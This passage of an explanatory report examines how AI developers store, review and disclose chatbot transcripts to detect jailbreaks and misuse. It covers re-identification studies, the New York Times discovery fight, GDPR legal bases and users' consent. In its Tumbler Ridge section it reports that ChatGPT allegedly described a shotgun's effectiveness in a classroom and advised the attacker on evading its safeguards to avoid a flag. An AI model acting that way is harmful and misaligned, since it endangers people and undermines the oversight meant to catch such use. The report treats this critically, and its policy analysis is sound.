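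Personal details may also be stored outside the transcript. ChatGPT has a memory, a list of facts about the user that it draws on in later conversations. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT created more than 95% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. Some entries recorded a passing symptom as a lasting description of the user's health.

### Why removing names does not make a transcript anonymous

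Tools that remove personal information from transcripts miss some of it. Mireshghallah's team found the passport number in WildChat conversations that had already been through such a tool. These tools are especially likely to miss names and addresses in an unusual format.

Even a tool that removed every stated personal detail would leave clues in the rest of the text. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket. Based on the success rates for each group, it got the country right for about 81% of users, the gender for 76% and the age bracket for 52%. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 43%, 66% and 40%. When the model identified the country or gender correctly, it usually needed only the first 5% of the user's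 history.

The country result is the strongest, but some users' countries were easy to guess. The model identified Brazilians mostly by their Portuguese, and local slang and currencies also remained in the text. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It mistook nearly half of the women for men, often because they asked technical questions, and many Pakistani users for Americans or Britons because they wrote fluent English. It placed no user over 45 in the right age bracket. Wrong guesses can also harm people if a company or an investigator acts on them.

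Country and gender alone rarely identify someone, but fewer people fit with each further detail, and a long transcript has many. Suppose, using invented figures, that the writer is a woman in her forties who lives in a city of a million people, works as a vet and has twins. If half of the residents are women, and one woman in ten is in her forties, 50,000 people remain. If one in 500 of those is a vet, 100 remain, and if one in fifty of the vets has twins, only two do. A colleague would probably recognize her from the same details.

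A developer could also remove mentions of her job, city and children, but the more it removes, the less useful the transcript becomes for investigating misuse. A reviewer who wants to warn a company under cyberattack needs its name, which is the kind of detail a removal tool looks for.

### Staff, thieves and the police

The developer's own staff are the most likely readers. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when OpenAI's systems flag a ChatGPT account or conversation, trained reviewers look at the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. One flagged message can therefore lead a reviewer to read many others. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. As described earlier, some developers limit and log this access.

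Security failures can expose transcripts to anyone. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database run by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Deleting text after 30 days limits how much a thief can take at any one time, but developers often exempt flagged conversations, which probably include many of the most sensitive ones.

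Police and other government agencies can demand transcripts. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US agencies need a warrant or its equivalent to get what a user wrote, while a subpoena is enough for other account data. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, OpenAI may hand over the text without either. It normally tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or the warning could endanger someone.

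US agencies can also ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. A chat that OpenAI would have deleted after a month could therefore be kept for six months while investigators seek a warrant. OpenAI sometimes contacts the police on its own initiative, as it did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting described below, when it discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

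### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of training its models on Times articles without permission. The Times has since sought the conversations of millions of people who have nothing to do with the dispute, as evidence of what ChatGPT does with the newspaper's articles.

In 2025 the court in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, so for a time users could not rely on deletion to remove a chat. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times had asked for all user conversations to be kept indefinitely, even those users had deleted. OpenAI fought the demand and says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

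The next dispute was over which conversations the news organizations could read. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), an article by the US law firm Jones Walker, reports that they asked for 120 million logs out of the tens of billions that OpenAI had preserved. (OpenAI says the Times had at first demanded 1.4 billion.) OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the news organizations accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organizations' works.

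Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI claims that its use of the articles was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original. Judge Wang considered unrelated conversations relevant because they could help show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for newspapers.

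Judge Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought those interests were protected well enough because the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the lawyers could do with the text. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI.

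In its objection to the production orders, OpenAI (2025) cited a law article by Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymization, and the research on donated histories supports that concern. The limits on access probably protect users more than the removal of names does. OpenAI says its controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant to the case, but a lawyer reading the sample could still recognize a neighbour from their chats.

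According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter against copying books and news articles. Other developers face similar demands. OpenAI points out that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate lawsuit.

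In July the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order, as Moreno reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can settle claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

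The sanctions dispute shows why a developer can't guarantee a retention period. Deleting a chat on schedule protects the user, but once a lawsuit begins, the other side may call it destroying evidence. A developer can avoid this problem only for text it never stored. A later section considers whether courts could obtain logs that customers hold instead.

### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

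On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Five of the victims were students and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the ban in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

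OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules on violent content, not for jailbreaking, and the dispute is over whether it should have warned the police about a possible danger to other people. The magazine Mother Jones later reported, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards to avoid a flag. If so, the model gave help that it should have refused. But neither account of the case describes her using a jailbreak to get that help, and a monitor that looked only for jailbreaks might have missed her conversations.

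The case matters for jailbreak monitoring because a developer that stores and reviews transcripts to enforce its own rules can also use them to judge whether a user is dangerous, and may come under pressure to do so. The next section covers the legal limits on such new uses.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had begun revising its referral rules before the shooting. Its letter says that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The criteria also cover users who may be about to commit violence but never mention a target, method or time. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

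The letter also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds for flagging violence. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a letter expressing regret that the company had not alerted the authorities.

#### What Canadian authorities did

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the attack. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company about its policies and its exchanges with Van Rootselaar. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered it to produce the information in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The commissioner is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its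 replies and whether those replies could influence behaviour.

The provincial government also sued OpenAI and pressed for changes to Canada's Criminal Code. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are pursuing claims in California, where OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused the request on 3 December. She allowed OpenAI to hide instructions for making explosives and other weapons, and one person's name, but ordered the parties to file the rest of the complaints publicly by 8 December. The parties still have to settle what to remove from an annex containing the full logs.

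OpenAI had argued that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation and conflict with privacy rules in British Columbia and a US law on stored communications. The judge replied that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy and the public has a right to see court records. The private chats, which OpenAI's reviewers first read in 2025, will therefore become largely public.

#### Should developers report more users?

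British Columbia argues that OpenAI was negligent because it had detected conversations about violence and told nobody who could act on them. A ban only removes a person's access to ChatGPT, and in this case it failed to do so. The police can visit the person, check for guns in the house and compare the report with what they already know. If a developer waits until a user names a place and a date, it may learn of the danger too late or not at all, as OpenAI acknowledges in its revised criteria.

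The main argument against a lower threshold is that it would affect many innocent people. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. Suppose 100 of them are planning an attack, and reviewers wrongly report one user in 100,000. The police would receive about 10,000 reports on people who were not planning an attack and at most 100 on people who were. Many users discuss violence because they are writing a novel, following the news or afraid of someone. A police visit can be frightening or dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. Fear of a visit might also stop people from telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts they do not want to act on.

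The right threshold depends on how well reviewers can separate the two groups, and there is little public evidence on that. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April statement gives the number of accounts the company bans for violence, or the number of its police reports that turn out to be justified. Tumbler Ridge shows that the old threshold missed at least one killer, but not how many harmless users looked equally alarming in June 2025. Publication of the conversations should at least let outsiders judge what the reviewers saw.

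Developers can also respond without calling the police. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, and it shares only what they need to keep the child safe. In April it announced a similar feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. A relative may know whether the user is serious, though in some families a relative is part of the danger.

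### Do people write differently if someone may read it?

In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than email but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

It is less clear that this makes them careful. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations and still wrote about drugs, sex and their relationships. Karnam and colleagues suspect that such users hold back, and report that even the heaviest WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 among their own donors. But the two groups used different services, and people may have had other reasons for keeping their WildChat conversations short. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that some may even have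 chosen WildChat for requests they did not want linked to their own accounts.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) found in interviews that students tended to share sensitive details when they thought the chatbot needed them. Some would not anonymize a prompt if doing so made the answer even slightly less accurate, and the time and effort involved also mattered. These students were weighing privacy against a better answer, and someone who thinks a message could lead to a police visit might decide differently.

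In the donated histories, users disclosed more each year, which suggests that most users have not become more guarded. The histories are weaker evidence about the people whom exposure would harm most, because those people may have refused to donate. They also cannot show what people decided not to ask. A better test would be to tell a random half of a service's new users, in plain words, that staff may read flagged chats, and then compare how often the two groups ask about subjects such as abuse, addiction or suicide.

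## What does data-protection law allow a developer to keep and read?

European law lets a developer check conversations for jailbreaks, but the developer has to justify what it reads, what it keeps and for how long. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers American developers that offer their chatbots to people in the EU (Article 3). It also covers live monitoring that stores nothing, because Article 4 defines "processing" to include almost any use of personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

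There is little official guidance on monitoring chatbots. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that regulators and academics have concentrated on training data and paid much less attention to users' everyday conversations. How the GDPR applies to jailbreak monitoring is therefore largely a matter of interpretation.

### Controllers and processors

Under Article 4, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a person uses ChatGPT or the Claude app directly, the developer is the controller. When a business uses the model, the business is usually the controller and the developer is the processor. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* assigns the roles this way for personal data in the business's prompts, and refers the business's users to the business's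 own privacy policy.

A processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions and must delete or return it when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires otherwise (Article 28(3)). Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks these rules by deciding for itself why and how the data is processed counts as a controller for that processing.

Suppose a Dutch insurer uses a model to summarize claims, and the developer keeps every claim for 30 days to look for attacks. The insurer decided to have the claims summarized, so it is the controller for that task and the developer is its processor. Under 2021 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, a processor may choose technical details such as software, but only the controller may decide which data to process, for how long and who may have access.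 If the insurer can't refuse the 30-day retention, the developer makes all these decisions for the claims it keeps, and makes them for its own purpose. That strongly suggests the developer is a controller for those claims.

The developer could reply that the insurer, by signing the contract, instructed it to keep the text. The EDPB accepts that a customer can remain the controller even if the provider writes the standard terms. The insurer also benefits from some of the monitoring, for example if someone steals its API key. This argument is fairly strong for security checks on the insurer's own account, but weaker if the developer compares the insurer's text with other customers' text or uses it to improve classifiers for everyone.

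A developer can avoid the breach described in Article 28(10) by openly taking on the controller's role in its contract. It then needs its own legal basis and has to answer people's requests to see or delete their data. The insurer needs a legal basis for giving the claims to another controller. Article 14 requires the developer to inform people whose data it got from someone else. If contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, it may publish the information instead, though a policyholder who has never heard of the developer is unlikely to find it.

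### Which legal basis fits monitoring?

A controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1).

| Legal basis | How well it fits jailbreak monitoring |
|---|---|
| (a) Consent | Badly, because a user can refuse or withdraw it |
| (b) A contract with the person | Weakly. The EDPB considers that monitoring customers to prevent fraud usually goes beyond what a contract needs, and people mentioned in a chat have no contract with the developer |
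| (c) A legal obligation | Only if EU or national law requires the monitoring |
| (d) Vital interests | In emergencies, such as a threat to someone's life |
| (e) A public task | Only if a law gives the developer that task |
| (f) Legitimate interests | Best, if the developer passes a three-step test |

Consent must be freely given, and users can withdraw it at any time (Article 7), so an attacker would refuse it. If the developer made consent a condition of using the chatbot, a regulator could doubt that people had given it freely. A user also can't consent for a relative or colleague whose details appear in the chat. Consent suits model training better than monitoring for jailbreaks, because a developer can leave out the people who decline and still train the model.

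The archived *Privacy Policy* gives legitimate interests as the legal basis for detecting misuse. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* explains that a company using this basis must identify a specific interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned.

#### The interest

Preventing misuse of a chatbot should qualify as a legitimate interest under the GDPR. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, name fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion on AI models gives detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection as examples.

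Helping the police is a weaker justification for keeping chats. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company like Meta cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with law enforcement to prevent and prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. A developer that keeps chats to stop attacks through its own service therefore has a better case than one that keeps them in case the police ask. Recital 50 of the GDPR recognizes a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime to the authorities. That could justify reporting a particular dangerous user, as in the debate over Tumbler Ridge, but would hardly justify storing everyone's chats.

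#### Necessity

Processing is necessary only if the developer could not reasonably achieve the same result as effectively by less intrusive means. This is the most contested step for retention. A developer that stores everything has to explain why the less intrusive methods described earlier, such as counting refusals or keeping only the most suspicious prompts, would miss too much.

#### The balance

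The developer then has to consider how sensitive the text is, how many people it affects, what could happen to them and what they reasonably expect. Restricting access to the text, logging each access and deleting the text early count in the developer's favour.

One weak point is that users may not expect people to read their conversations. Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Christakis argues that chatbots that feel personal encourage people to confide in them, while the terms covering what people write are long and scattered. A warning would help, but he also cites the EDPB's view that telling people not to share sensitive information is not enough, because it risks shifting responsibility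 onto them.

Anyone whose data a company processes on this basis can object for reasons related to their own situation (Article 21). The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A developer could probably refuse an attacker's objection, but would find it harder to refuse one from a domestic-abuse survivor who wants an old, harmless chat removed from the safety store.

### Further limits on stored text

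#### New uses and long storage

Under Article 5, a developer may collect data only for specified purposes and may not reuse it in incompatible ways. The archived *Privacy Policy* allows Anthropic to train safety classifiers on flagged chats, which is close to the original purpose of detecting misuse. It also mentions training "internal generative models", a broader use that would need more explanation. Anthropic separates the text from the user's ID before training but reserves the right to reconnect them to enforce its rules, so the text remains personal data.

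The GDPR also requires a developer to keep no more data than it needs, for no longer than it needs, but it sets no fixed time limit. Christakis found that companies can keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them, and may keep safety scores for seven years. A score contains none of the user's words, but it can mark someone as a suspect long after the developer has deleted the text that could clear them. A developer should therefore have to justify each period separately.

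#### Sensitive data

Article 9 is probably the hardest part of the GDPR for any form of monitoring to comply with. It prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that the person has clearly made public, legal claims and a substantial public interest set out in law, but not legitimate interests.

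Zaman and Hoque found health information in about a fifth of the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so a developer cannot assume such data is rare. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. On a strict reading, a developer would therefore need an Article 9 exception to store or even scan everyone's chats.

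The Court has been more flexible with search engines. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), it applied the prohibition to Google when somebody asked for a search result to be removed, and did not require Google to check every page in advance. A developer could ask for similar treatment, since it cannot know what people will type. The comparison fits a live classifier better than a transcript store, because the developer chooses to create the store.

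Under Article 10, a company may also generally process data about criminal offences only under official control or if a law authorizes it. A file stating that a user probably tried to commit fraud could fall under this rule.

#### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Closing the account of a freelancer who depends on it could have such an effect, though stopping one reply is unlikely to. Such decisions are allowed only if the person explicitly consents, a law authorizes them, or they are necessary for a contract with that person. If the decision relies on consent or a contract, the person must be able to have a human review it.

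The archived *Privacy Policy* says that Anthropic makes no decisions of this kind by automated means alone. But Article 22 still applies if an employee simply approves whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. Producing a monitor's score could similarly count as an automated decision if reviewers almost always follow it.

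#### Impact assessments

The GDPR requires a controller to write an impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to create a high risk, and it lists large-scale use of sensitive data as one such case (Article 35). The developer must explain why the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the developer must consult a regulator before starting (Article 36).

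The GDPR does not require developers to publish these assessments. A published summary would show whether a developer had considered storing chats for seven days, or storing only flagged chats, before it chose 30 days.

### Three monitoring policies compared

No EU regulator is known to have ruled on the policies compared here, so the conclusions are analysis rather than settled law.

#### Checking every message and keeping nothing

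A policy of scanning messages automatically and then deleting them has the best chance of passing the legitimate-interests test. The monitor can't find harmful messages without scanning harmless ones too, so the developer can easily show that the checking is necessary. No person reads the messages, and no transcripts remain that could be stolen or demanded by a court.

Article 9 remains a problem because the classifier still processes medical and other sensitive details, if only for a moment. Users may also find it harder to challenge a block without a record of the conversation. The policy also misses attacks that show only across several conversations. For those attacks, a regulator cannot call it an equally effective alternative to storage, which weakens the privacy case against storage.

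#### Keeping only flagged conversations

Here the developer can give a reason for keeping each conversation. In the earlier example, it would keep about 10,000 harmless conversations instead of nearly all 10 million.

The store would hold more text from people whose work resembles misuse, such as toxicologists, and an unusually large share of alarming or intimate material. How well the policy meets the storage rules depends mostly on how the developer handles false alarms. Once a reviewer clears a conversation, the developer has little reason to keep the full text for another two years. It might keep a few examples to correct the classifier, after removing as many identifying details as possible.

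#### Keeping all traffic for 30 days

Blanket retention is the hardest policy to defend, but a developer can argue that decomposition attacks are designed to avoid flags and that some attacks last for weeks. A fixed deletion date and logged access also strengthen the developer's case.

However, almost everyone whose conversations are stored is innocent, and developers have not published the evidence that the necessity step requires. A developer could make a stronger case by publishing how many attacks it found only by searching unflagged text, and how old that text was. If nine in ten useful searches went back less than a week, keeping everyone's text for a month would be hard to justify.

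The Court of Justice also ruled against blanket storage in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), striking down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's calls and locations for at least six months. That case concerned a duty imposed by law, so it doesn't decide what a private company may do for its own purposes. But the directive covered only who contacted whom, when and where, while a transcript contains the conversation itself.

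Limiting retention to the most capable models, where a missed attack could do the most harm, makes the policy more proportionate, but it does little to help a law firm or clinic that needs one of those models.

### What regulators have said about chat logs

The most detailed findings come from Canada. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a three-year investigation into ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes how they examined OpenAI's collection and use of personal information to develop and run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of its seven issues is monitoring for misuse. The office's full report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), also excludes what businesses do with OpenAI's models through the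 API.

The findings on users' chats therefore concern training. The regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate need to use chats to improve its models, and that the benefits were proportionate to the remaining risk. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices found that OpenAI should have got express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and many users probably did not know that human trainers might read them. Quebec's regulator found that the free web version did not inform people properly, and that training on chats should have been off by default.

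OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made several commitments, including to tell logged-out ChatGPT users, before their first prompt, that their chats may be reviewed and used for training. The federal office considered its complaint conditionally resolved. Alberta and British Columbia did not, according to the OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). They objected to OpenAI's collection of personal data from public websites, which has little to do with monitoring.

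Some of the reasoning could still apply to safety review. If users did not expect trainers to read their chats, many may not expect safety staff to either. The finding on retention is also relevant. OpenAI had released the models without a final policy on how long to keep personal information, though it says it now has formal retention schedules.

The consent finding is harder to apply here. Canada's federal privacy law relies mainly on consent, but it lets a company collect information without consent to investigate a broken agreement or a breach of the law, if asking first would compromise the information. This exception fits investigating a suspicious account better than storing everyone's chats.

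European regulators have also focused on training. In April 2023, Italy's data-protection authority told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as its legal basis for training on their data, and to use consent or legitimate interests instead. The authority did not decide whether OpenAI could keep chats to look for jailbreaks.

### Duties that push developers towards monitoring

#### The EU AI Act

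The GDPR limits what developers keep, but the EU's AI Act gives them reasons to watch how people use their models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must also protect the models against theft, keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities.

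These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Article 55 doesn't mention chat logs. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance, gives more detail. Its safety chapter commits them to monitoring their models after release, and suggests methods such as user feedback, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, watching public forums and privacy-preserving logging. The code also lists filtering prompts and replies as a possible safeguard. It requires developers who follow it to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but sets no minimum period for ordinary transcripts.

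A developer would struggle to justify storing all traffic as a "legal obligation" under Article 55 of the AI Act, since it can comply in other ways. The Act also leaves the GDPR in force. But Article 55 can strengthen the legitimate-interests case, because it shows that EU lawmakers consider the risks serious and expect developers to reduce them.

#### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

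Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. They must then preserve the contents of the report for a year. This helps explain why OpenAI keeps possible abuse images for manual review even under zero data retention.

The statute governs what providers do after finding such material but does not require them to search for it, so a company that never looks will have less to report. A developer also cannot use an American statute as its "legal obligation" under the GDPR, which recognizes only EU and member-state law for this purpose. For users in Europe, it would need another legal basis, most likely legitimate interests.

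### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The existing GDPR applies for now, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. Talks could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

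The most relevant proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI systems. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states opposed it in April. However, their October text includes a version of it as Article 88bis. A monitor is usually an AI system, so Article 88bis could well cover jailbreak detection.

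Accounts differ on how much the article would change. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in using personal data for AI, including chats from decades ago. TecnoAndroid reports that under the text, developing or operating an AI system is not a legitimate interest in itself, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data and what alternatives it considered. If TecnoAndroid is right, a developer that stores all traffic would face much the same questions as today.

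The member states also dropped the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object and kept the ordinary right under Article 21. An unconditional right would have let attackers opt out of monitoring, which is also the problem with relying on consent.

Other changes would affect stored transcripts more directly:

- A new exception would allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the member states added safeguards to it. This could ease the Article 9 problem, depending on the final wording.
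- The definition of personal data would stay the same. The Commission had wanted to narrow it, but the member states refused, as reported by White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.
- A new Article 25a would clarify when data without names still counts as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data may be personal for the company that can identify people and not for an independent recipient that cannot. A developer that can link a chat to an account would gain little from this, but an outside researcher who received carefully stripped records might.
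- Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the regulator, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. A leak of readable chats would probably still qualify.

### Health-data contracts in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but a federal law, HIPAA, protects medical information held by hospitals, doctors and health insurers. A hospital that sends patients' records to a developer must first sign a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what the developer may do with them. The developer must protect the records, report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends.

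HIPAA does not forbid the developer from storing the text temporarily. The contract may also let the developer use patient information for its own "proper management and administration". Searching for misuse of the hospital's account might qualify. Comparing patients' records with other customers' prompts is less likely to, so a hospital would benefit from a contract that states whether the developer may do this, how long it keeps the text and who can read it.

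HIPAA, the federal medical-privacy law, generally does not protect symptoms that people type into an ordinary chatbot about themselves, because the developer is not acting for a hospital or insurer. It can therefore cover a test result when a doctor enters it but not when the patient does.

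## Do users accept having their conversations monitored?

Most chatbot users have agreed to monitoring, because the terms they accepted when they signed up allow it. But they may not know about it, and might not approve if they did. Studies of privacy policies show what consumers have agreed to, and research on online contracts suggests that few people read the terms they accept. There is much less evidence on whether users approve. Businesses tend to read their contracts more closely, and in 2026 some held off on using a new model because its developer insisted on keeping their text.

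### What consumers agree to

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined what six American companies told consumers about their chats as of May 2025. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market by some estimates. The researchers followed the links from each company's main privacy policy and opened a new account with each chatbot to collect the documents shown to users. They labelled 28 documents by hand, using categories based mostly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels.

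All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the finding for Amazon is based on a notice in the chatbot. Every company also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Meta said it kept information for as long as it needed it to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or other people's interests.

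Users would have had to search for this information. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents, and almost every company described some practices only in secondary pages. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary pages. King and colleagues found it hard to check their own answers across so many documents, and thought doing so might be practically impossible for consumers.

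Christakis looked more closely at human review in his February 2026 comparison of five chatbots, which covered their help pages, warnings and settings screens as well as their policies. The table lists each company's stated reasons for letting people read chats and how long it could keep the text.

| Chatbot | Stated reasons for human review | Storage of reviewed or flagged chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Improving the system, checking compliance with its rules, investigating misuse, customer support | No separate period clearly disclosed |
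| Gemini | Providing and improving the service, safety, handling feedback | Reviewed chats up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity |
| Claude | Preventing abuse, investigating security incidents, improving Claude (depending on the user's settings and feedback) | Flagged chats up to two years; safety scores up to seven |
| Grok | Improving the model, investigating misuse, legal duties | No separate period clearly disclosed |
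| DeepSeek | General security and operations | No period clearly specified |

The companies rarely explained what would lead them to select a chat for review, and users typically had no way to find out whether anyone had seen a given conversation.

Both studies rely on what companies disclose, so neither can show how often staff read chats or whether those staff follow the rules. Other evidence suggests the disclosures can understate how exposed users are. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one user from the chats the workers shared.

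### Opting out of training does not stop monitoring

Many chatbots have a setting that lets users opt out of having their chats used to train the developer's models. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary of King's study, advises people to opt out whenever they can. But opting out does not turn off safety monitoring. Christakis found that developers typically reserve the right to keep using those chats for safety and abuse prevention.

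Opting out of model improvement does not fully stop training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company may still use flagged chats to improve its internal safety models, enforce its rules or advance its safety research. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* confirms that this includes training models for its Safeguards team.

A crime novelist might opt out of model training by turning off the setting labelled "Help Improve our AI models", then ask Claude how a character could poison a rival. If a classifier wrongly flags the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and use it to train the next classifier. The novelist probably didn't expect that opting out wouldn't cover flagged chats.

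Anthropic had an exception for flagged chats before it began training on consumers' chats by default. The archived February 2025 policy discussed earlier already included it, and otherwise allowed training only if users opted in or reported the material. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records that the company reversed the default that August, with effect from 25 September, and kept the exception.

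There are good reasons for the exception. A classifier trained without real attacks would miss more of them, and attackers would opt out of training if they could. False alarms are useful too, because a corrected example of the novelist's chat could teach the classifier not to flag novelists. But a single switch labelled as a choice about improving models covers fewer uses than a reader would expect. Christakis recommends separate explanations and controls for training, product analysis and safety. Users might not be able to turn off the safety use, but they would know about it.

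### Do people read the terms?

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters chose a quick sign-up that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it should have taken around half an hour to read. Almost all of the students missed clauses in the terms of service that gave the company their first-born child as payment and allowed it to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

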